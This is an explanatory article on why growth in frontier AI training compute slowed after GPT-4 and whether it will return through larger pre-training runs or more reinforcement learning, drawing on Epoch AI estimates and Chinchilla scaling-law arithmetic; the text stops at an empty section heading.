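# How frontier AI training compute could return to its growth trend: larger pre-training runs or more reinforcement learning

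## Training compute, its growth trend and the slowdown after GPT-4

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, improved for years largely because developers kept increasing it. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest training runs kept growing, but the best models mostly came from runs not much bigger than GPT-4's. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Rapid growth could resume through larger runs of pre-training, the first stage of training, or through much more of the reinforcement learning that follows it.

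### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and code and has it predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers track progress with the pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average error on text held out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The error for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it after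 the first three words, and the loss is the average of these errors over all tokens. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki treats pre-training as the source of a model's intelligence and argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques only harness what it produces.

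Pre-training produces a base model, which does little reliably except continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions of the same kind. Post-training makes the model usable. It commonly begins with fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts tokens, but on a much smaller set of good example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

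The kind of RL most relevant here uses tasks that a computer can check. A developer first builds an RL environment, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a faulty program with tests that a repaired version must pass. The model attempts the same task several times, often writing out a long chain of reasoning, and a program scores each attempt. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. The adjusted model then moves on to the next tasks. Developers need a way to check solutions, but they don't have to write the solutions themselves. With this method, the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because the scores don't differ. Developers therefore need a steady supply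 of tasks near the limit of what the model can do.

Most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI is a research nonprofit whose database supplies most of the public estimates in this field. It says this changed around September 2024, when the first "reasoning models" showed that developers could scale up post-training effectively.

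### Counting the calculations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip.) For pre-training there is a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ FLOP, or 6e24 (a 6 followed by 24 zeros). Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count. In RL, the model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes in an attempt, and about six more if the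 algorithm then trains on that token.

Developers of leading models now seldom disclose parameter or token counts, so outsiders often estimate training compute from the hardware instead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most about 3.1e14 operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, a typical assumption, they would have performed about 2e25 FLOP in 95 days.

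Estimates of training compute are imprecise. The notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch AI's database, give 90% intervals for three confidence levels: a factor of 3 either way for figures with good technical documentation, 10 where the inputs are less certain, and 31 for educated guesses. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, and Our World in Data says many of these are the newest leading models.

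### The final run, R&D compute and total compute

Training compute, as defined above, covers only the final run, meaning the pre-training and post-training that produced the released model. R&D compute also includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, failed runs, and models that are never released. A company's total compute includes all of this plus inference, which means running finished models for users.

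Epoch AI estimates from press reports of OpenAI's finances that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and a further $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The estimates for Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, draw on accounts the companies had just published in order to list on the stock exchange. The final run's share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does.

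Confusing the three leads to wrong conclusions, especially about GPT-5. Its final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks that developing it, experiments included, probably took more, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Total compute has grown even faster. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before. Anthropic's chips and data centers cost almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

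Even if only the final run is counted, it is unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. The estimates generally leave that compute out.

### The fivefold trend

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing by a factor of roughly 10,000 in total. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found fourfold to fivefold annual growth for several different groupings of models, so the result does not depend on one particular grouping.

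The growth trend depends on how "frontier" is defined. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* defines a frontier model as a language model that ranked among the top five by training compute at the time. The trend also counts the top five by compute, so it can include a mediocre model from a large training run and miss an excellent one from a modest run. This hardly mattered up to GPT-4, because the models trained with the most compute were generally also the best.

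### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI's model numbering reflects how much the company once expected training compute to grow. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute, so a half number would stand for about tenfold. On that scale, GPT-5 would have needed a training run of at least 1e27 FLOP. Extending the trend of fivefold growth a year from GPT-4 gives about the same figure by the summer of 2025.

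The record looks quite different. The table's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 come from the hardware arithmetic above. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. The other figures are Epoch AI's own.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2e25 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 1e25 to 5e25 | 0.5 to 2.4 |
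| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | about 1e26 to 5e26 | 5 to 22 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5e26 | about 24 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | no figure; probably below GPT-4.5 | unknown |

Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Growth of four to six times a year over the same period would have produced models with 32 to 88 times GPT-4's compute. The estimates are too uncertain to establish whether a particular model used 1.5 or 4 times GPT-4's compute, but errors of that size across many models cannot explain the difference between 3 times and 32 times.

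GPT-4.5 was the exception to the slowdown among OpenAI's models. The midpoint of its estimated training compute range is close to ten times GPT-4's, the increase its name implied. GPT-5 followed six months later and used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model.

Meanwhile the largest runs kept growing. The first model that Epoch AI put above 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Grok 4 came out five months later at about 24 times GPT-4, which works out at just under fourfold growth a year since March 2023, around the bottom of the trend's confidence interval. These heavier models did not clearly win, though. Transformer notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, and Epoch AI makes the same observation about Meta's oversized Llama 4 Behemoth. Size and quality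 had come apart. (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, of September 2026, now has the highest estimate, at about 9.4e26 FLOP.)

### What paused and what did not

People summed up this period as "scaling is dead" or "pre-training has stalled", and misunderstood one another because these phrases can mean several things. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three. The first is the scaling law, the measured relationship between compute, model size or data and loss on held-out text. The second is the yearly increase in the compute that developers use to pre-train a frontier model. The third is the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute, meaning how much more useful the model becomes.

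Growth in training compute slowed after GPT-4, at least for the best models. Ord estimates that it fell from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold. Epoch AI's figures imply a sharper slowdown for the leading group, whose training compute grew threefold over two and a half years, or about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about five years, compared with 17 months at fivefold annual growth. Growth in R&D compute and total compute did not pause.

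There is no good evidence that the scaling law broke. Ord, who is sceptical about the returns to pre-training, does not claim that it did and would not be surprised if the curve had no kink. The OpenAI staff whom Lockwood quotes still described test loss as scaling predictably when they discussed GPT-4.5. Outsiders would need a plot of loss against compute to check this properly, and Raschka has asked for one, but the curve that OpenAI published in November 2026 plots loss against dates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss on that curve fell slowly from 2022 until early 2026 and then about seven times faster. The slow period is compatible with an intact law, because loss falls less in a year when a developer makes fewer tenfold increases in compute, even if each increase lowers loss by exactly as much as the law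 predicts.

It is harder to establish how much a tenfold increase in compute is worth in practice. Ord thinks its value has fallen, possibly because developers had already trained on all the books and had only poorer text, such as forum comments, left to add. His main evidence is GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute but disappointed OpenAI, which soon withdrew it. The Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-4.5 failed commercially, but this comparison is a poor measure of how much the extra compute helped. The two models came from different companies with different data and post-training, and GPT-4.5 was released without the reasoning training that was then improving its competitors. Measuring the effect of compute alone would require comparing base models of each size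 after applying the same training recipe, including post-training. OpenAI has published no such comparison for GPT-4.5, so the evidence that each tenfold increase is worth less remains much weaker than the evidence that developers were making fewer of them.

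## Why compute growth slowed

After GPT-4, most developers stopped giving each new model many times the compute of the last one. There are five proposed explanations: reinforcement learning (RL) was a cheaper way to improve models, the clusters for larger runs weren't ready, large models cost too much to serve, OpenAI's pre-training runs went wrong, and pre-training had begun to yield smaller gains. More than one could be true, but they lead to different forecasts. Larger pre-training runs should return when the data centers open if developers were only waiting for clusters, but if pre-training no longer improved models enough to justify larger runs, further growth has to come from RL or something new, even with new data centers.

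### RL was the cheaper purchase

Epoch AI made the fullest case for this in September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which was puzzling because more training compute usually makes a better model.

The argument starts from the old ratio of pre-training to post-training compute, which was 100 to 1. At that ratio, tripling post-training adds about 2% to the total, while tripling pre-training nearly triples it. The new reasoning methods made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, so a company with limited compute would scale up post-training first.

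To illustrate the saving, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training gives the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. These dollar figures are only illustrative, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods were worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but warns that this estimate is rough, rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

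Although OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with less compute, it could also have gone further by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or by post-training the smaller model until its total compute reached GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare compute. Developers need many experiments to make RL work at a new scale, and each experiment takes more compute with a bigger model because the model has to write out all its attempts. They also need time to design and collect good tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at it. On this account, OpenAI therefore pushed post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

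Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, took a similar view in a post that Transformer quotes. He wrote that pre-training is "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". When returns are log-linear, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Pre-training had long had log-linear returns, while RL still had better returns because developers had spent so little on it.

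Developers can scale up RL quickly without adding much to total training compute only while RL is a small share of that total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Tripling RL compute from there would double total training compute, and tripling it again would multiply the total by 2.5. Epoch AI concluded that RL could not keep growing at that speed for much more than a year. It forecast that GPT-6 would reverse the drop in training compute, using far more than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, and the later estimate for GPT-6 Astra supports this forecast. Epoch AI added that the return to trend might not last, since pre-training data or RL environments could run short, and it left open whether the growth would come from pre-training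 or RL.

This is a persuasive reconstruction of OpenAI's choice, but the low price of RL can't fully explain it. Even a $500 million run is under 6% of OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025, so OpenAI could have paid for both RL and a larger pre-training run, unless time and experiments were the real limits. The explanation also fits Google poorly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that at launch Google had used less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on pre-training it. They also say Google gained a great deal from larger pre-training runs, so at least one leading developer was not choosing cheaper RL over larger pre-training runs.

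Toby Ord doubts that training compute will return to its growth trend when RL's quick gains end. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he argues that those gains came from a very low starting point and that further increases of that kind will soon be impractical. He expects most later gains from reasoning models to come from longer chains of reasoning, which use more compute when a model is run, not when it is trained.

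### The clusters were not ready

A training run of 1e27 FLOP, roughly what GPT-5 would have needed to keep to the old schedule, was barely possible in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that the run would take at least 200,000. Running at a third of their peak speed, 200,000 H100 GPUs would need almost six months to complete it. To reach a hundred times GPT-4's compute in about the time GPT-4 took, OpenAI would have needed some 800,000 H100s, each about as powerful as three of the older A100s.

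In practice, You said, OpenAI would have had to tie up around half its chips for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, serving users already took 44% of its compute, so almost nothing would have been left for experiments.

The chips also had to be close together, because they constantly exchange updates to the model during pre-training. Splitting a run between distant data centers makes it less efficient. According to Transformer, xAI's Colossus in Memphis was the only single site thought large enough. OpenAI had faced this problem with GPT-4.5. Its chief system architect said that no single cluster had enough compute for that run, so the company split it across several.

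You thinks the old schedule was unrealistic anyway. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold a year. A three-year schedule might be feasible, though it would still require capacity to grow almost fivefold a year. He expected no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

All this explains why OpenAI didn't attempt such a run in 2025, but not why it chose a smaller run for GPT-5 after it had already found the chips for GPT-4.5. It also doesn't explain why most leading models stayed below three times GPT-4's compute while their developers' stocks of chips kept growing. Those companies could have made runs of five or ten times GPT-4's size, and xAI made one of 24 times. Most developers were unwilling to take enough chips away from users and experiments, so the shortage was partly a matter of priorities.

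This route back to the growth trend is the simplest of the five, because pre-training runs grow when the large new data centers open. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that people were dismissing pre-training before those data centers had produced anything. He wrote that people should "let the labs cook" because data centers take time to build.

### Large models cost too much to serve

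Doubling a model's size roughly doubles the compute needed to run it, and with enough users, running a model can take more compute than training it. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6e24 FLOP. Processing 100 trillion tokens for customers would take 2e25 FLOP, more than three times as much. A developer expecting that much use has good reason to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data than would be optimal if only training compute mattered.

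*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) traced the effect on model size. Parameter counts rose from 117 million in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, and then fell. Erdil put GPT-4o at around 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion, estimating from speed and price because OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither number. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. A model as large as GPT-4 could not comfortably run that fast on the chips of the time. Erdil said his GPT-4o estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

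Erdil's main explanation is the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which left developers with far more users to serve than they had planned for. Reasoning models also made cheap, fast tokens much more valuable, because a model may write ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees. Finally, developers made a one-time correction after research published in 2022 showed that their models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on.

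But these are reasons to build smaller models, which don't necessarily use less training compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B has about as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but used much more compute, because Meta trained it on far more tokens. Serving costs would slow compute growth only if something stopped developers from offsetting smaller models with more data. A developer who cuts parameters tenfold needs ten times as many tokens to keep training compute the same. Good text was already getting scarce, so serving costs explain the slowdown best in combination with a data shortage.

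Part of the slowdown may also come from how people count training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to match a larger one, often on text the larger one wrote. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), another SemiAnalysis report, says that Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Opus. According to the report, Anthropic finished training Opus, which improved as its scale predicted, but kept it in-house to write training data and score answers for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet improved significantly and cost about the same to run. SemiAnalysis names no source for this account. If the account is true, Anthropic made a large training run that no estimate of Sonnet's training compute includes.

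Serving cost is a weaker explanation for GPT-5's training compute because OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it, as Epoch AI points out. Epoch AI isn't sure how much serving cost mattered for GPT-5. It clearly mattered for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI sold at $150 per million output tokens, fifteen times GPT-4o's price.

If this explanation is right, base models will grow, perhaps slowly, as better hardware makes them cheaper to run. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that model sizes would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that. The first prediction looks wrong for OpenAI, since Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5 used the same base model as GPT-4o.

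### OpenAI's pre-training runs went wrong

This account comes mainly from SemiAnalysis. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run that was "broadly deployed for ..." since GPT-4o in May 2024. The claim is one sentence in a long report on Google's chips, meant to show how hard pre-training is and how well Google's hardware had handled it, and the report gives no source or evidence for it. OpenAI also completed a full-scale run for GPT-4.5 and released the model, so the claim is true only if "broadly deployed" excludes a model that OpenAI soon withdrew. The withdrawal doesn't show that the training failed, because a company can withdraw a model over its price.

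In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel added that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and that 18 months of improvement had come from post-training alone. They said OpenAI had by then fixed its pre-training problems. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, August 2026) also said the problems were over, and that a much larger model, code-named Doug, was in development. Neither report describes what went wrong with pre-training.

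The three reports come from one firm, so they are closer to one source than three, and repetition has made the claim look better supported than it is. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls it "common knowledge" that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and links those words to Kourabi and Patel.

Loss figures that OpenAI's Pachocki released in November 2026 provide some indirect evidence. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, which came between them, is the exception. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about the same as GPT-4.5 did fourteen months earlier. The figures may be unreliable because the test set is small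 and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a product of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

Even if the figures are sound, training compute could have stayed flat because OpenAI's larger runs failed or because it didn't attempt any. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI kept reusing GPT-4o's base model, that is weak evidence that larger runs failed. In Epoch AI's illustration, a new base model of similar size would have cost tens of millions of dollars, which is very little for OpenAI, and newer methods should have made it better or cheaper to serve. OpenAI seems unlikely to have passed that up for so long by choice.

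OpenAI's own statements are more ambiguous. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that Pachocki described progress that way at the release of GPT-5.5, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model capped a two-year research effort. Either a company recovering from failed runs or one returning to pre-training after concentrating on RL might say these things.

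gw offers a timeline. OpenAI fixes its pre-training around March 2026, applies two years of accumulated research all at once, and then uses the chips it has meanwhile acquired for a few progressively larger runs. Five or six months separate the base model of GPT-5.5 from that of GPT-6.2, and the biggest runs take three or four months, so there was time for this. gw doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it. It would mean a burst of growth through pre-training, followed by something slower once OpenAI had used up the backlog.

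Events at OpenAI alone can't explain the industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though, according to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's large run had gone well.

### Pre-training had begun to pay less

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. His change of mind drew attention because he had co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist, and been one of the leading advocates of scaling. The European think tank CFG reports in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that leaks to the press described the same trend at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In December, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024).

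Sutskever's reason was a lack of new data. In a passage quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he said that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters kept adding compute while the data stayed the same, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said the field had reached peak data. In November 2025 he went further, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that cannot outspend the largest developers and would benefit if research mattered more than scale.

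The data argument is a forecast, so it could be right even if every run so far had produced the expected gains. The claim of a plateau concerns results developers already had, and in 2024 the public evidence for it was mostly leaks. Patel and colleagues dismissed the leaks as noisy and vague, and cited Claude 3.5 Opus as a large model that had scaled properly.

GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and seemed to prove Sutskever right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that there was "a magic to it", but its coding disappointed people. That disappointment is weak evidence, because OpenAI had released the model without reasoning training. Its benchmark gains over GPT-4 were roughly on the earlier trend, and on OpenAI's loss figures it was well ahead of GPT-5.2, which came out ten months later. The extra pre-training therefore produced a better base model, but it gave less improvement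 than the same money would have bought in RL at the time, as one would expect from Epoch AI's argument. GPT-4.5's reception therefore doesn't show whether pre-training had stopped yielding gains or RL had just become a cheaper way to improve models.

Evidence from other companies and from 2026 weighs against a general plateau. Kourabi and Patel, who regard RL as the main source of recent gains, still say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from scaling up pre-training. Raschka says that pre-training never plateaued and was just "boring" while everyone watched RL. OpenAI's loss has also fallen much faster since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year according to Cotra and Denain. But better methods may explain more of that fall than larger runs do, so Sutskever could still be right that pre-training "as we know it", with more compute on the same data, would improve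 models little. In that case, growth would come from RL or from new kinds of data and new methods.

Each explanation can also fail in its own way:

| Explanation | Predicted route back | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| RL was the cheaper purchase | RL, pre-training or both, once RL is a large share of the training bill | RL spending catches up with pre-training and total training compute still doesn't grow |
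| The clusters were not ready | Larger pre-training runs soon after the big sites open | Developers with enough chips for 1e27 FLOP at one site keep making much smaller runs |
| Large models cost too much to serve | Larger base models, at the pace at which serving gets cheaper | Serving costs fall a long way and base models stay small |
| OpenAI's pre-training runs went wrong | A burst of larger pre-training runs at OpenAI, then slower growth | Internal records show that OpenAI chose not to attempt larger runs |
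| Pre-training had begun to pay less | RL, new data or new methods | A much larger run on similar data, with equal post-training, gives a clearly more useful model |

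## The case for a return through larger pre-training runs

People who expect growth to return through larger pre-training runs make two claims. The first is that more compute still produces a better base model, by an amount researchers can estimate beforehand. The second is that developers held back from larger runs mainly because they lacked suitable hardware, which they are now getting. Sebastian Raschka relies mostly on the first claim, and Josh You of Epoch AI mostly on the second. The most detailed versions of the case come from Trevor Chow, who tested whether GPT-4.5 had fallen short, and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong.

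### What tenfold compute buys

The first claim rests on a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted an equation to the final loss of each:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large those two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The reducible loss is everything above E.

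A developer with a fixed amount of compute C has to divide it between parameters and tokens, since C ≈ 6ND. At the best division, adding 1% more parameters and removing 1% of the tokens leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The two terms then stay in a fixed proportion as compute grows, and substituting back into C ≈ 6ND gives

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the 2022 values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70, which is a cut of 30%. Each further tenfold increase cuts 30% of what is left. The formula has no plateau, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by a smaller amount.

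The 30% reduction also applies only to the reducible loss, which is already small. At GPT-4's roughly 2e25 FLOP, the formula puts it at about 0.14 out of a total of 1.83. Ten times the compute would lower the reducible loss to 0.10 and the total by only 2%, to 1.79. The formula does not predict how much more useful a model becomes when its loss falls by 0.04, so Toby Ord's doubts about the value of each tenfold increase in compute are compatible with the formula being exactly right.

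Because α and β are similar, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means roughly three times as many of each. This was new in 2022, when the accepted advice for a tenfold increase in compute was 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text and outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, with a lead of more than seven points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

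Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in one of the original plots and refitted the same equation. They found that the published values were slightly off because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values (E = 1.82, α = 0.348, β = 0.366) imply an exponent of 0.178, so tenfold compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%. That is a larger share than under the original fit, but the higher E leaves less loss to remove. At GPT-4's compute, the reducible loss is only about 0.08, and a tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.03, compared with 0.04 under the original fit.

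Two papers give figures in between. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that a theoretical exponent of one sixth closely fits the best models in the Chinchilla data, which makes the cut 32%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the standard formula fits relatively poorly and that a small neural network better predicts the loss of held-out runs. The network gives an exponent of 0.16, which makes the cut 31%.

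All four estimates fall between 30% and 34%, so the result depends little on the curve-fitting method. But they all come from the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence about today's models. Training Chinchilla took 5.8e23 FLOP, and a run of 1e27 would be about 1,700 times larger. The experiments also used hardly any repeated text, so the formula assumes that a developer can always find more new text.

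A somewhat wrong split between parameters and tokens wastes little compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular shortcut for choosing the split, which Meta used for Llama 3. On Meta's data, the shortcut overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60%, but at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, that error wastes only 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million.

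This predictability is an advantage over reinforcement learning (RL). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that pre-training had public trends across many orders of magnitude, while RL had no publicly known scaling law. A company about to use 200,000 chips for months can at least forecast the loss it will get from pre-training.

### Chow's test of GPT-4.5

Users were disappointed with GPT-4.5, and a forecast of its loss wouldn't have reassured them. Chow's essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* argues that they were comparing it with the wrong models. GPT-4 had followed GPT-3.5 directly, so users saw the whole improvement at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, many versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models, and each made GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 less surprising.

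To isolate the effect of pre-training compute, Chow used eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. He assumed that Meta's methods had improved little in that time, so differences in the models' benchmark scores should come mostly from compute. He fitted a curve of score against pre-training compute and used it to predict GPT-4.5's scores, taking GPT-4's compute as 2.5e25 FLOP and GPT-4.5's as ten times that. GPT-4.5's actual scores matched or exceeded the predictions.

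However, Meta post-trained the Llama models and OpenAI post-trained GPT-4.5. If OpenAI was better at it, GPT-4.5 could land on the Llama curve even if its extra pre-training had helped less than expected. A commenter on the essay raised a similar objection, noting that post-training had become more effective from one GPT generation to the next and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks people use. The commenter thought it very hard to know the truth without access to the base models.

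Applying the curve to GPT-4.5 also requires a long extrapolation. The curve ends at the largest Llama 3 model, which took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, and GPT-4.5 took six or seven times as much.

Chow describes a second version of the calculation, which starts from GPT-4's scores and adds the improvement that the Llama curve implies. It also assumes that better methods made compute four times as efficient each year. The results are very similar, but over the two years between the models, that assumption adds a factor of 16 to the factor of 10 from compute. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the predicted improvement therefore comes from better methods, so a match between prediction and result can't show that the tenfold increase in compute contributed as much as predicted.

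GPT-4.5's scores give no sign that pre-training had stopped working, and people who took the model's reception as proof that pre-training had hit a wall read too much into it. However, Chow's conclusion that "scaling still works" needs more evidence than these scores provide.

Like Epoch AI, Chow thinks developers turned away from large models because they had found cheaper improvements. He lists RL, fine-tuning on synthetic examples, and training on better text towards the end of pre-training. He expected RL to lead for a while longer.

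But Chow also expected RL to become expensive in two ways. First, customers want help with many kinds of work, so a developer relying on RL has to build tasks for each kind, and training in one area can make the model worse in another. For example, he says models tuned for conversation play chess worse than models closer to their pre-trained state. Second, reasoning models write long chains of thought, which makes them expensive to run, and at some point a larger model that reaches the answer in fewer tokens becomes cheaper to use. Pre-training improves a model across all subjects at once, so Chow thinks developers will eventually find it better value for money.

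Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 later provided an example of the saving on tokens. TBPN Digest's *Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), a summary of an interview with an Anthropic researcher, reports that Opus 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding score with about a quarter of the tokens. That made it cheaper to run, although Opus is the higher tier. The result fits Chow's prediction but doesn't establish it, since Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.5 to be brief during RL.

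### Why new clusters take years to show up in models

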